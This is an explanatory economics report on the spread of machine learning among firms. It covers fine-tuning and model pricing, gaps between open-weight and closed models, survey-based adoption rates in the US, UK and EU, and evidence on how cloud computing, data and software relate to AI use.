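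Sometimes experienced staff agree about which garments to reject but can't explain how they decide. Labelled examples then work better than instructions, and an engineer can use them to fine-tune a language model. Changing all the model's parameters would be expensive, so engineers often use low-rank adaptation, a method that researchers at Microsoft published in 2021. A layer of the model may contain a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Low-rank adaptation keeps these weights fixed and adds to the table the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in the smaller tables, about 0.4% of the number in the full table.

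### Choosing between the two routes

| | Download the weights | Pay per request |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Computers and an engineer's time, however little the firm uses the model | A fee for each request, and nothing when idle |
| Privacy | Data can stay on the firm's own computers | Data go to the supplier |
| Control | The firm can modify the model and keep it indefinitely | The supplier can change the price or withdraw the model |
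| Skill | An engineer to install and maintain the model | A programmer to connect the service |

Paying per request would cost the retailer less and require less skill. At Opus 5.5's price of 0.8 cents per photograph, the retailer would need almost 39 million returns a year before its bill matched the rent for those 13 GPUs.

Privacy may matter more to a hospital or a bank. Suppliers generally promise to protect business customers' data, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has questioned such promises. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, reports his warning that customers hand over their proprietary data as well as paying for tokens. Nadella was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time.

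Suppliers can withdraw the models they rent out, which regularly creates work for their customers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many suppliers, and found that the typical supplier stopped serving a version after 16 months. An OpenRouter customer can switch models by changing one piece of text in a program, but the new model may treat shadows or faded denim differently, so the retailer has to repeat its checks. A downloaded model doesn't create this work, because it keeps working as it did on the first day.

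People who can modify a downloaded model can also remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. This matters more for a model that could help with hacking or biological weapons than for one that sorts clothes.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

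How far open-weight models lag depends on the test. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten when they are private. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. A firm's own task is more like a private test, so public rankings may overstate how well open-weight models will do on it.

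A delay of a few months hardly matters for many tasks. Zhang and colleagues tracked leading models on OpenRouter and found that a model's share of the tokens used for programming halved in nine weeks as customers moved to newer models, while its share in translation did not decline. Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025 most of the best-value models at low and medium cost were open-weight, while closed models had the highest scores.

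Few ordinary businesses have taken advantage of this. In September 2026, only 3.6% of the firms on Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, were using open-source or Chinese models (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Even firms that never use an open-weight model may benefit if competition from such models forces other suppliers to charge less.

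### The falling price of a given standard

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in June 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or about fourfold a year. This comparison understates the change, because the newer model is also far better.

To account for differences in quality, researchers estimate the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. For other tests and performance levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

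Gundlach and colleagues estimated a much slower fall in price, 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of completing a whole test because many newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and so can cost less per token but more per question. On one science test, the fall was 31-fold a year at the highest range of scores they studied but only 1.7-fold at the lowest, so users with easy tasks may have gained much less than the averages suggest.

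Zhang and colleagues estimated that prices fell 71% a year from February 2024 to October 2026 for models of equal capability, speed and other features. At that rate, the retailer's $800 bill would fall to $232 after one year and $67 after two.

The retailer would have to switch models to save this much. Suppliers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and nearly all of the price drop that Zhang and colleagues measured came from new models that offered more for the same money. Exceptions include OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026.

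### Why bills can rise when prices fall

In the summer of 2026 many firms complained that their AI bills were growing. O'Brien quotes Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings, who said that people had realised the tools were "quite expensive" once the bills arrived. Falling prices are compatible with this, because

bill = number of requests × tokens per request × price per token

and the first two quantities can rise faster than the third falls. Firms also tend to move to better models. While the price of fixed capability on OpenRouter fell by 71% a year, the average price that customers actually paid per token fell by only 17%. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

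The retailer has a fixed number of returns, so its bill can grow only if it uses more tokens on each one or chooses a more expensive model. If Opus 5.5 used 2,000 tokens to reason about each photograph, the yearly cost would rise from $800 to $4,800, still far less than a person would cost. An agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, might also look up the customer's history, compare earlier photographs and draft an email. If that took 100,000 input tokens per return, the input alone would cost $40,000 at full price. The actual bill would probably be lower, because suppliers charge less for text the model has already processed, but the retailer would have to decide whether the extra work was worth the money.

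A small group of firms spends far more on AI than most. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the median firm using Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the top 1% spent $10,200. At those rates, a company with 200 employees would spend about $39,000 a year at the median and $24 million in the top 1%. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

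By autumn, many firms were limiting their bills. Roytburg reports that companies were steering employees towards cheaper models by default. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that businesses used more tokens in August and September without spending more on them. In October the average price fell by another 21% while total AI spending rose by 1.65%, which suggests that the same businesses used over a quarter more tokens than in September.

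## How many organisations use machine learning, and what counts as use

Spending records such as Ramp's cover only one company's customers. To estimate how many organisations use machine learning at all, economists rely mostly on surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025, whose estimates of AI adoption range from 18% to 78%. Much of the difference comes from what each survey's designers chose to count.

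### What an adoption rate counts

An adoption rate is the share of organisations that use a technology. Suppose that in 2025 the clothing retailer still has people sorting its returns, but one of its 200 employees drafts advertisements with a chatbot. The retailer counts as a firm that uses AI in a business function, because marketing is one. It doesn't count as a firm that develops AI or, on a strict reading, as one that uses AI to produce its goods or services. If the manager who fills in the survey doesn't know about the chatbot, they will answer no to questions about all three. They may also forget the spam filter on the company's email, which very likely relies on machine learning.

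Researchers also have to choose between counting firms and counting workers. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if firm *i* uses AI and 0 if it does not, and let *n*ᵢ be its number of employees. Then

firm-weighted rate = Σ*a*ᵢ / number of firms

employment-weighted rate = Σ*n*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ

The employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not the workers use it themselves. The retailer adds 200 workers to the numerator, although only one of them has used the chatbot.

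The two rates differ because a few large firms employ most people and large firms use AI more. The table combines Allen's figures on American firms and jobs with adoption rates from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The adoption rates are averages of six Census Bureau surveys up to 4 October 2026. The rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees is approximate because it merges four smaller groups.

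| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by firms gives

0.95 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%

and weighting it by jobs gives

0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

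The same answers from the same firms produce both figures.

### How new wording raised the American rate

The Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. It sends the survey to 1.2 million businesses in rotation and publishes new results every two weeks. At first it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In the first month, 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

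The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the rate rose from about 7% in the first quarter of 2025 to about 10% late that year. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and the rate jumped to 17%. Only about three points of the ten-point rise during 2025 were growth under the same question, and the other seven appeared when the Bureau changed the wording.

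The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old question was meant to capture AI in production and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A factory that wrote its brochures with a chatbot had to answer no until November, but a law firm could already have answered yes because its service consists largely of documents. The change therefore made the largest proportional difference in industries that make physical things. Allen calculates that the new wording raised the rate by 159% (7.5 percentage points) in manufacturing and by 47% (10.6 points) in professional services.

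European data show that a survey asking only about AI use in production can miss most of the firms that use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey that asks about AI use for any purpose. According to the St. Louis Fed, only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

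Applying the European pattern to the American 7% gives an estimate of 34% for any purpose, twice what the Bureau found with its new question. The St. Louis Fed suggests that question format explains some of the difference. European firms go through a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, which may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. American firms get one general question with a few examples. Eurostat also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but doing the same in the American data changes little. Another possibility is that the European pattern doesn't hold in the United States. Applied to the American rate of 10% in October 2025, it predicts 45%, which is even further from the Bureau's result.

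The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. Following a presidential order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this used to be called AI, and gives new examples. This time the new wording seems to have had little effect on the results. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the Bureau's results, gives a national rate of 24.6% in the last survey before the change, and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

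### Did machine learning spread rapidly in the 2010s?

According to Stanford's AI Index Report 2021, machine-learning jobs rose from 0.1% of American online job adverts in 2013 to 0.5% in 2020. Downloads of the main frameworks and the number of new machine-learning projects on GitHub also rose.

The best evidence on firms is much less dramatic, and comes from the first Annual Business Survey. The Census Bureau and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics sent it to about 850,000 firms in 2018, and 69% replied. Firms stated how much they had used each technology on a list in producing goods or services in 2017. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) counted five of these technologies as AI: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. It used the usable answers from about 447,000 firms,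 weighted to represent more than 4 million.

5.8% of firms used at least one of the five technologies, and another 1.1% were testing at least one. Weighted by employment, the share using them was 18.2%. Fewer firms reported using machine learning by name: 2.9%, or 8.5% weighted by employment. The five technologies do not match machine learning exactly. A guided vehicle can follow a magnetic strip without a trained model, while voice recognition usually depends on one.

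Rapid growth in machine-learning job adverts is compatible with these low rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of adverts is a fivefold increase, but 199 of every 200 adverts are still for other kinds of work. The extra adverts may also come from the same few employers. Suppose an economy has 990 small firms that post five adverts a year each and ten large firms that post 500 each. If each large firm advertises one machine-learning job in 2013 and five in 2020, and the small firms advertise none, the share of adverts rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, while the share of firms hiring for machine learning stays at 1%.

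Real adoption was similarly concentrated. Most firms with more than 5,000 employees used some AI in 2017, and over a quarter of the largest used it intensively. The retailer's break-even calculation would predict this. But very large firms are a tiny share of all firms, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. McElheran and colleagues point out that surveys by consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte reported much higher adoption at the time because they questioned a disproportionate number of large companies.

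Job adverts and downloads are also indirect measures of how many firms use machine learning. An advert shows that an employer wants a specialist, so counting adverts misses a shop that rents a prediction service and needs no specialist. Download counts include students and hobbyists, and a single company can add thousands if its servers reinstall the framework each time they test new code.

One year's survey cannot show how fast adoption was growing. If almost no firms used AI in 2012, growth to 5.8% by 2017 was fast. But McElheran and colleagues took the small number of firms testing AI as a sign that no large jump was coming. Machine learning spread rapidly among developers in the 2010s, and most of the very largest firms were using some form of AI, but an ordinary firm probably had no direct experience of it.

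Later surveys do not show the trend either, because the Bureau changed the question. Its rate for September 2023 was 3.7%, lower than the 5.8% for 2017, even though ChatGPT had appeared in between. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's chart shows a rate of no more than about 5% in late 2023, yet large firms are unlikely to have given up AI since 2017. Firms probably reported less use because the later survey asked one general question about the last two weeks, while the earlier one listed specific technologies and asked about a whole year.

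### The figures for 2026

The Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its two-weekly survey between November 2025 and February 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 replies in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied, a far smaller share than in 2018, so the result depends more on whether respondents were typical.

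The rate then rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, with the question's wording unchanged. Firms had predicted much of this rise. In the winter survey they expected a rate of 22% within six months, and the actual rate passed that level in early August. The think tank EIG found that firms' six-month predictions of their own AI use had also been fairly accurate under the earlier question.

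Adoption in the United Kingdom appears to have grown faster. The government's survey found that 32% of businesses used AI in 2026, up from 16% a year earlier, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April. In a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be

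1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 3,503) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The real margin of error is probably somewhat larger, but chance is very unlikely to explain a doubling. Technopolis Group, which helped to run the 2025 survey, reported that 5% of businesses were planning to adopt AI and 80% had no plans to. Existing users and businesses planning to adopt AI together made up only 21%, so many of the firms using AI in 2026 must not have been planning to a year earlier.

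A survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found a similar result. In June 2026, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, up from about 12% in September 2023. The rate for smaller businesses was 28%.

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) gives 2025 as its latest year, when 20% of EU businesses used artificial intelligence. That figure may already be well out of date, because Finland's rate rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Use may not have grown as much in other countries, since Finland was already far above the EU average in 2025.

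The highest figures come from surveys of executives. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI.

| Source | Firms covered | Period | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US employers | Winter 2025–26 | 18% (32% by employment) |
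| Kent Applied, from Census data | US employers | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25% |
| Ingham, from the government survey | UK businesses | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| Eurostat | EU businesses with 10 or more employees | 2025 | 20% |
| Statistics Finland | Finnish enterprises | Spring 2026 | 55% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |

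The 78% in Allen's comparison comes from the American part of the executive survey. That figure is weighted by employment, and 27% of the executives who answered worked at firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 2% of those who answered the Census survey. Allen thinks such differences in who and what the surveys count are probably the main reason for the gap.

The Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate, published a month after Allen's note, casts doubt on this. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the remaining 46 points must have other causes. Executives may know about uses that the person filling in a Census form does not, and about 10% of Census respondents answered that they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Firms accustomed to the old question may still report only substantial use.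 Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to claim that their firms are keeping up, though nobody has measured how much this affects their answers.

Surveys of workers give another figure. In Allen's third survey, 41% of American workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, at work. Their employers do not always count this as the firm's use. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. The Census and UK government surveys are the most useful for judging whether machine learning has become accessible to organisations, because they count a small shop and a multinational as one firm each. The executive survey is better for showing how many people work somewhere that uses AI.

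### Which firms use AI

In the 2018 survey, adoption rose steadily with firm size. Firms in the top 1% of their industry by employment were almost nine percentage points more likely to use AI than firms in the bottom half. By 2026 the smallest firms no longer had the lowest rate. In Willison's averages, 23.3% of American firms with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than the 21.1% of those with five to nine. Many very small firms are new, and new firms tend to use AI more. The owner of a three-person business can also start using a chatbot without asking anyone, and will know about it when answering the survey.

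McElheran and colleagues separated age from size by comparing firms of similar size in the same industry. The oldest firms were one to two percentage points less likely to use AI than firms younger than their industry's median age. The executive survey also found less AI use at older firms and at firms with older directors. Among start-ups in the 2018 survey, 31.5% of the main owners of AI-using firms had an advanced degree, compared with 22.4% of all main owners. The early users were therefore not a random selection of new businesses.

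Differences between industries have changed more. In 2017 manufacturing and information led with about 12% each, while finance, insurance and real estate were below 6%. By the end of 2025, when the Census question covered any business function, finance was at about 30% and professional services at about 33%, while Allen's figures imply only about 12% for manufacturing. The questions differ too much to compare the levels, but manufacturing has lost its lead. By then firms could also easily buy models that write text, which are more immediately useful to accountants than to factories.

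Some of the highest rates of AI use in 2017 were outside the technology industry. More than 23% of medical and diagnostic laboratories and 19% of doctors' offices used AI, compared with 16% of software publishers. Voice recognition was especially common in health care and legal services, so many of these early users may simply have bought dictation software.

Retailers have lagged in AI use throughout. About 4% used it in 2017 and about 14% in May 2026, when 19.8% of all American businesses and 39.7% of those in the information sector did. In the UK, 58% of information and communication firms used AI in June 2026, compared with 13% of construction firms. The UK government survey found that 45% of real estate firms used it.

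### How much they use it

A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or only occasionally asks a chatbot for a slogan. Most users seem closer to the second case. In the American winter survey, 57% of firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. The most common task for which workers used AI tools was writing and editing.

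British firms report similarly limited use. Between September 2023 and June 2026, the share of larger businesses using AI nearly tripled, but the average number of AI technologies per business using AI rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. Large language models were the most common, used by 18% of businesses with ten or more employees. Only 12% used machine learning to process data, which is closer to what a firm in 2017 would have meant by the term.

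Of the British businesses with ten or more employees that used AI, 10% described their use as extensive. That is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. In 15% of the businesses, more than half the employees used AI in their daily work. Among users, 17% of the smallest firms reported extensive use, compared with 9% of the largest, though managers in large firms were often unsure how extensive their firm's use was.

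Surveys that define use more broadly find more users, but not deeper use. In a European Commission survey published in October 2026, 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers assign work or assess staff. Most of these companies described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

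Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues personally used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the previous three years, and almost as many reported no effect on productivity. They expected much larger effects over the next three years, including an average productivity gain of 1.4%.

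## Whether software, cloud and data worked jointly, and what else drove the spread

Surveys of AI adoption often record which other technologies firms use, and firms that use AI usually also have digital records and cloud services. This fits the claim that free software, rented computing and plentiful data worked jointly. But "jointly" can mean several things, and saying that an organisation needed one of these inputs can be a much stronger claim than it sounds.

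### What "joint" can mean

In the strictest sense, software, computing and data worked jointly if an organisation without one of them would have got nothing from the other two. This is trivially true in general, because nobody can fit a model without some code, computing and data. The usual explanation holds only if organisations could not have managed without *free* software, *rented* computing and the *newly plentiful* data of the 2010s.

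A weaker claim is that the inputs are complementary, meaning that each makes the others more valuable. Let *V*(*c*, *d*) be what a model earns for a firm in a year, where *c* is 1 if the firm has plenty of computing power and 0 if it has little, and *d* is the same for data. Computing and data are complementary if

*V*(1, 1) − *V*(0, 1) > *V*(1, 0) − *V*(0, 0)

The left side is the gain from more computing when the firm has plenty of data, and the right side is the gain when it has little. Suppose a bank's fraud model saves $100,000 a year with little computing and little data, $150,000 with more computing only, $200,000 with more data only, and $600,000 with more of both. Extra computing is then worth $400,000 a year to the bank if it has the data and $50,000 if it doesn't. The bank can do without plenty of either, since the model saves some money in every case.

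When the inequality is reversed, the inputs are substitutes, as with pretrained models and labelled photographs. If the clothing retailer trains a network from scratch, going from 600 photographs to 20,000 cuts the error from about 39% to 10% on the learning curve with a 4% floor. If a pretrained network already reaches 10% with 600 photographs, the extra photographs can cut the error by at most another six points. Downloading a model therefore makes additional data less valuable to the retailer, even though the model's makers needed a great deal of data.

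The costs of the inputs may also add up without any input affecting the value of another. Suppose software, computing and data each cost $60,000, and each cost can fall to $10,000. A firm goes ahead with a project if it is worth more than the total cost.

| Costs that have fallen | Total cost | Project worth 100 | Project worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | No | No |
| One | 130 | No | No |
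| Two | 80 | Yes | No |
| All three | 30 | Yes | Yes |

The project worth 100 needs any two of the three cuts, so no single cut is necessary. The project worth 50 needs all three. If data became cheap last, someone watching the second firm might conclude that data was the decisive cause, even though each cut saved 50.

Even when costs simply add together, cuts to them can look complementary across a whole economy. Small projects are probably more common than large ones, so suppose that 125 projects are worth more than 180, 250 are worth more than 130, 500 more than 80, and 1,000 more than 30. Cutting the total cost of a project from 180 to 130 then makes 125 more projects worthwhile, cutting it to 80 adds another 250, and cutting it to 30 adds another 500. Each cut adds more projects than the last because more projects have values in the range it covers. If project values were spread evenly,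 each cut would add the same number.

Real costs are much less equal than these. Nearly all of the starting cost of the retailer's bare-bones system was engineering, so free labels and free computing together would have reduced that cost by only 3%. For a project like this, the important savings come from reducing the engineering work, for example with a framework or a pretrained model.

### Cases that did without one of the three

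AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is the best-known case of success without the cloud. Its parameters, about 60 million, were too many to train on one of the team's gaming GPUs, which had 3 gigabytes of memory each, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split the network across two. They got about 15% of the test pictures wrong when allowed five guesses per picture, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

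So even the best result of its time didn't require rented computing. It may still have required cheap computing, but that came from the market for video games. The team didn't need a ready-made framework either, because Krizhevsky could write the GPU code himself, though few companies had anyone who could. The public dataset was the only item on the usual list that the team could hardly have replaced.

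The contest also suggests that computing and data were complementary. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 had about as many pictures as AlexNet, but without large networks trained on GPUs, they did much worse. Large networks would also have failed without the pictures, because they learn little from a handful of examples per category. But three specialists at a university built AlexNet, so it is better evidence of how the technology improved than of how an ordinary business gained access to it.

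Many business models need far less than AlexNet did. Suppose the retailer wants to predict which orders customers will send back, and has 300,000 past orders with 20 facts about each. At 8 bytes per fact, the table takes up

300,000 × 20 × 8 = 48 million bytes

or 48 megabytes. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold it more than 160 times over, and scikit-learn could fit decision trees to it without a GPU. The retailer needs software, which it could also have bought, and its own records. A public dataset would be useless to it, and renting a computer would only add a bill. Predicting which customers will cancel a subscription or pay an invoice late is a similar job.

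If the retailer sorts photographs with a rented general-purpose model, its requirements are almost the opposite. It needs the supplier's computers but no framework or training data of its own. The inputs an organisation needs depend on its task and on whether it builds a model or buys access to one. Not every adopter therefore needed all three, though for many adopters each input could still have made the others more useful, or each could have added to the total cost.

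### AI users usually have digital records and cloud services

The most detailed American evidence comes from the 2018 survey that put AI use at about 6% of firms. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) describes a hierarchy of technologies, with storing business information digitally at the bottom, buying cloud services in the middle, and advanced technologies such as machine learning and robotics at the top. Most firms at each level also had the technologies below it. Firms with an advanced technology almost always bought cloud services, and most machine-learning users had several kinds of digital information and ran three or more IT functions in the cloud.

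Some of this overlap would occur even if the technologies were unrelated. After filling in missing answers, Zolas and colleagues estimated that 90.2% of firms that kept business information stored some of it digitally, and that 78.4% of firms with any IT function bought some cloud service. If AI users were no different from other firms, roughly four in five would have bought cloud services anyway.

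AI users differ from other firms, above all in size. Weighted by employment, 98.9% of firms had digital information and 94.3% had cloud services, so nearly all firms in a mostly large group would have both. The researchers also estimated missing answers about a firm's use of advanced technology partly from its answers about digital information and the cloud, which would build some of the hierarchy into any result that includes these estimates.

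More specific pairings are harder to explain by chance. Zolas and colleagues found that the technologies most closely associated with machine learning, machine vision and language processing included storing production information digitally and analysing data in the cloud. Both were among the less common uses of digital storage and the cloud, and are plausible inputs to a model.

Most firms with the technologies lower in the hierarchy did not use AI. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used the following year's survey, in which 34% of American firms used cloud computing between 2016 and 2018 and 3.2% used AI. Even if every AI user was also a cloud user, more than nine in ten cloud users had no AI. *Embracing the Digital Transition* reports a similar gap in Italy, where over half of firms with at least 20 employees had adopted the cloud by early 2024 but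 only 13% had adopted AI.

The two American estimates of cloud use, 78% and 34%, differ so much that the base rate is uncertain. The earlier survey covered eight IT functions separately, and the estimate excludes firms that had none of them, while the later survey used a general question. If the true rate was nearer 34%, the finding that almost every AI user also used the cloud would be much more striking.

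### Regressions of AI use on cloud and data

Unlike a simple count of overlaps, a regression can compare firms of similar size. Hainsworth (2023), in *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?*, analysed 6,468 British businesses surveyed in 2019, of which 11% used AI. The table shows the difference in the chance of using AI associated with each characteristic, holding the other characteristics, turnover and employment constant.

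| Characteristic | Coefficient | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses data from big-data sources | 0.172 | 17.2 |
| Personalises its website | 0.108 | 10.8 |
| Trains IT specialists | 0.064 | 6.4 |
| Uses the cloud | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| Employs IT specialists | 0.013 | 1.3 (not significant) |

Data use is much more closely related to AI use than cloud use is. Part of this relationship comes from the definitions, because Hainsworth counted a firm as an AI user if it reported "other methods of big data analysis", and such a firm is very likely to have big data. All the characteristics together explain only 16% of the variation in AI use, and Hainsworth does not treat the relationships as causal.

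Nor can these coefficients show whether cloud and data are complementary. The equation adds 3 points for the cloud whether or not the firm uses big data, because Hainsworth did not include a term for having both. A test would need something like

chance of using AI = β₁ × cloud + β₂ × data + β₃ × (cloud × data) + other characteristics

A positive β₃ would mean that the cloud increases AI use more among firms with data than among firms without it. A firm with both would then be more likely to use AI than if the two effects simply added together.

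*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found similar relationships in other countries, using official surveys of firms in 15 countries between 2017 and 2023. Firms using AI and other advanced technologies often had cloud computing, fast broadband, and software for managing customers and resources. AI use was associated with a measure of a firm's other digital technology in all nine countries with data, and with computing skills in five out of six.

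Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries, rather than individual firms, in 15 European Union countries between 2021 and 2025. They compared AI adoption with conditions measured beforehand. Industries with more computing training and expertise adopted more AI, as did those with more organisational capital, which mostly means past investment in management. Digital access made no significant difference. This measure combined staff internet access, very fast broadband and having a website, so we can infer little from it about renting computers.

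Cette and colleagues also used firms' own reports of what kept them from using AI. In the years up to 2024, industries with more complaints about cost, or about law and privacy, had fewer firms using at least three kinds of AI. In 2025 neither kind of complaint made a significant difference. The obstacles that mattered that year were missing data, missing expertise, incompatible systems and a lack of useful applications, which the researchers group together as "mismatch". These obstacles occur together so often that the regression could not separate their effects, so it does not show whether firms mainly lacked data or expertise.

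None of these studies measured whether a firm used a free framework. They allow comparisons of the cloud with data, or of data with skills, but they leave out free software, one of the three causes in the usual explanation.

### Why inputs found together may not be causes

A simple example shows how size alone can link AI to the cloud. Imagine 900 small firms, of which 50% use the cloud and 2% use AI, and 100 large firms, of which 95% use the cloud and 40% use AI. Within each group, cloud users are no more likely than others to use AI. There are then

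- 18 small AI users, 9 of them with the cloud
- 40 large AI users, 38 of them with the cloud

Of the 58 firms that use AI, 47 (81%) use cloud computing, compared with 54.5% of all firms. Yet giving a firm cloud computing would not change its chance of using AI.

Comparing firms of the same size solves that problem but leaves others. An ambitious manager may buy both technologies without one leading to the other. A firm may also move its records to the cloud because it has already decided to use AI.

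Economists have two standard tests for whether inputs are complementary. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) applies both to Chinese listed companies. The demand test checks whether firms with more of one input also choose more of the other. The performance test checks whether each input raises performance more when a firm also has the other, which is the inequality above. The performance test is usually more informative, because ambitious or large firms may choose more of both inputs even if the two aren't complementary. However, better-run firms may get more out of everything they buy, which can also distort the performance test.

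Zeng and colleagues measured a company's AI capability from its reports, recruitment and assets, and used patents to measure how far researchers had already combined AI with the company's technical fields. AI capability was associated with larger gains in productivity and innovation in fields where researchers had combined the two more extensively, so a company's AI capability and the state of its field passed both tests. The study did not examine software, cloud and data as the inputs.

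Zolas and colleagues came closer by sorting American firms into eight groups, one for each combination of digital information, cloud services and advanced technology. Firms with more of the three were more likely to report a new product or process. That alone doesn't show that the technologies are complementary. If each added 5 percentage points to the chance of innovating, firms with all three would be 15 points ahead even if no technology made another more useful. Caldarola and Fontanelli's French data are more suggestive, because small firms got extra growth from rented software only if they already used another digital technology. However, that growth was in sales, which is very different from training a model.

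### A tax break for owning computers

The closest thing to an experiment on the cloud's role comes from British tax law. From April 2008, the Annual Investment Allowance let firms deduct the cost of new equipment, including computers, from taxable profits, up to a yearly ceiling. The government changed the ceiling several times, between £25,000 and £1 million. Fees for cloud services didn't qualify, so the allowance made owning a server cheaper relative to renting one.

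DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024), in *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?*, compared firms by how much they invested in 2005 and 2006, before the government announced the policy. The allowance gave firms a reason to spend more on equipment only if they had been investing less than the later ceiling, since spending above it did not qualify.

The firms with the incentive bought more equipment, as the government intended. Their investment in computer hardware rose by about 41% compared with the other firms between 2007 and 2013. But their cloud adoption rate was 16.5 percentage points lower, a large gap given that the average rate was 28%. By 2019 they were also about 18 percentage points less likely to analyse big data and 2.7 percentage points less likely to use AI.

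The firms had more hardware of their own but used less AI, which is surprising if computing power is all that matters. DeStefano and colleagues conclude that the cloud complements big data and AI in a way that a firm's own servers do not. One possible reason is that many firms bought AI rather than building it. In Hainsworth's British data, an outside business had implemented the AI at 66% of the firms that used it. For these firms, the cloud may have mattered less as a source of GPUs than as a way to receive the supplier's product and send the supplier their data.

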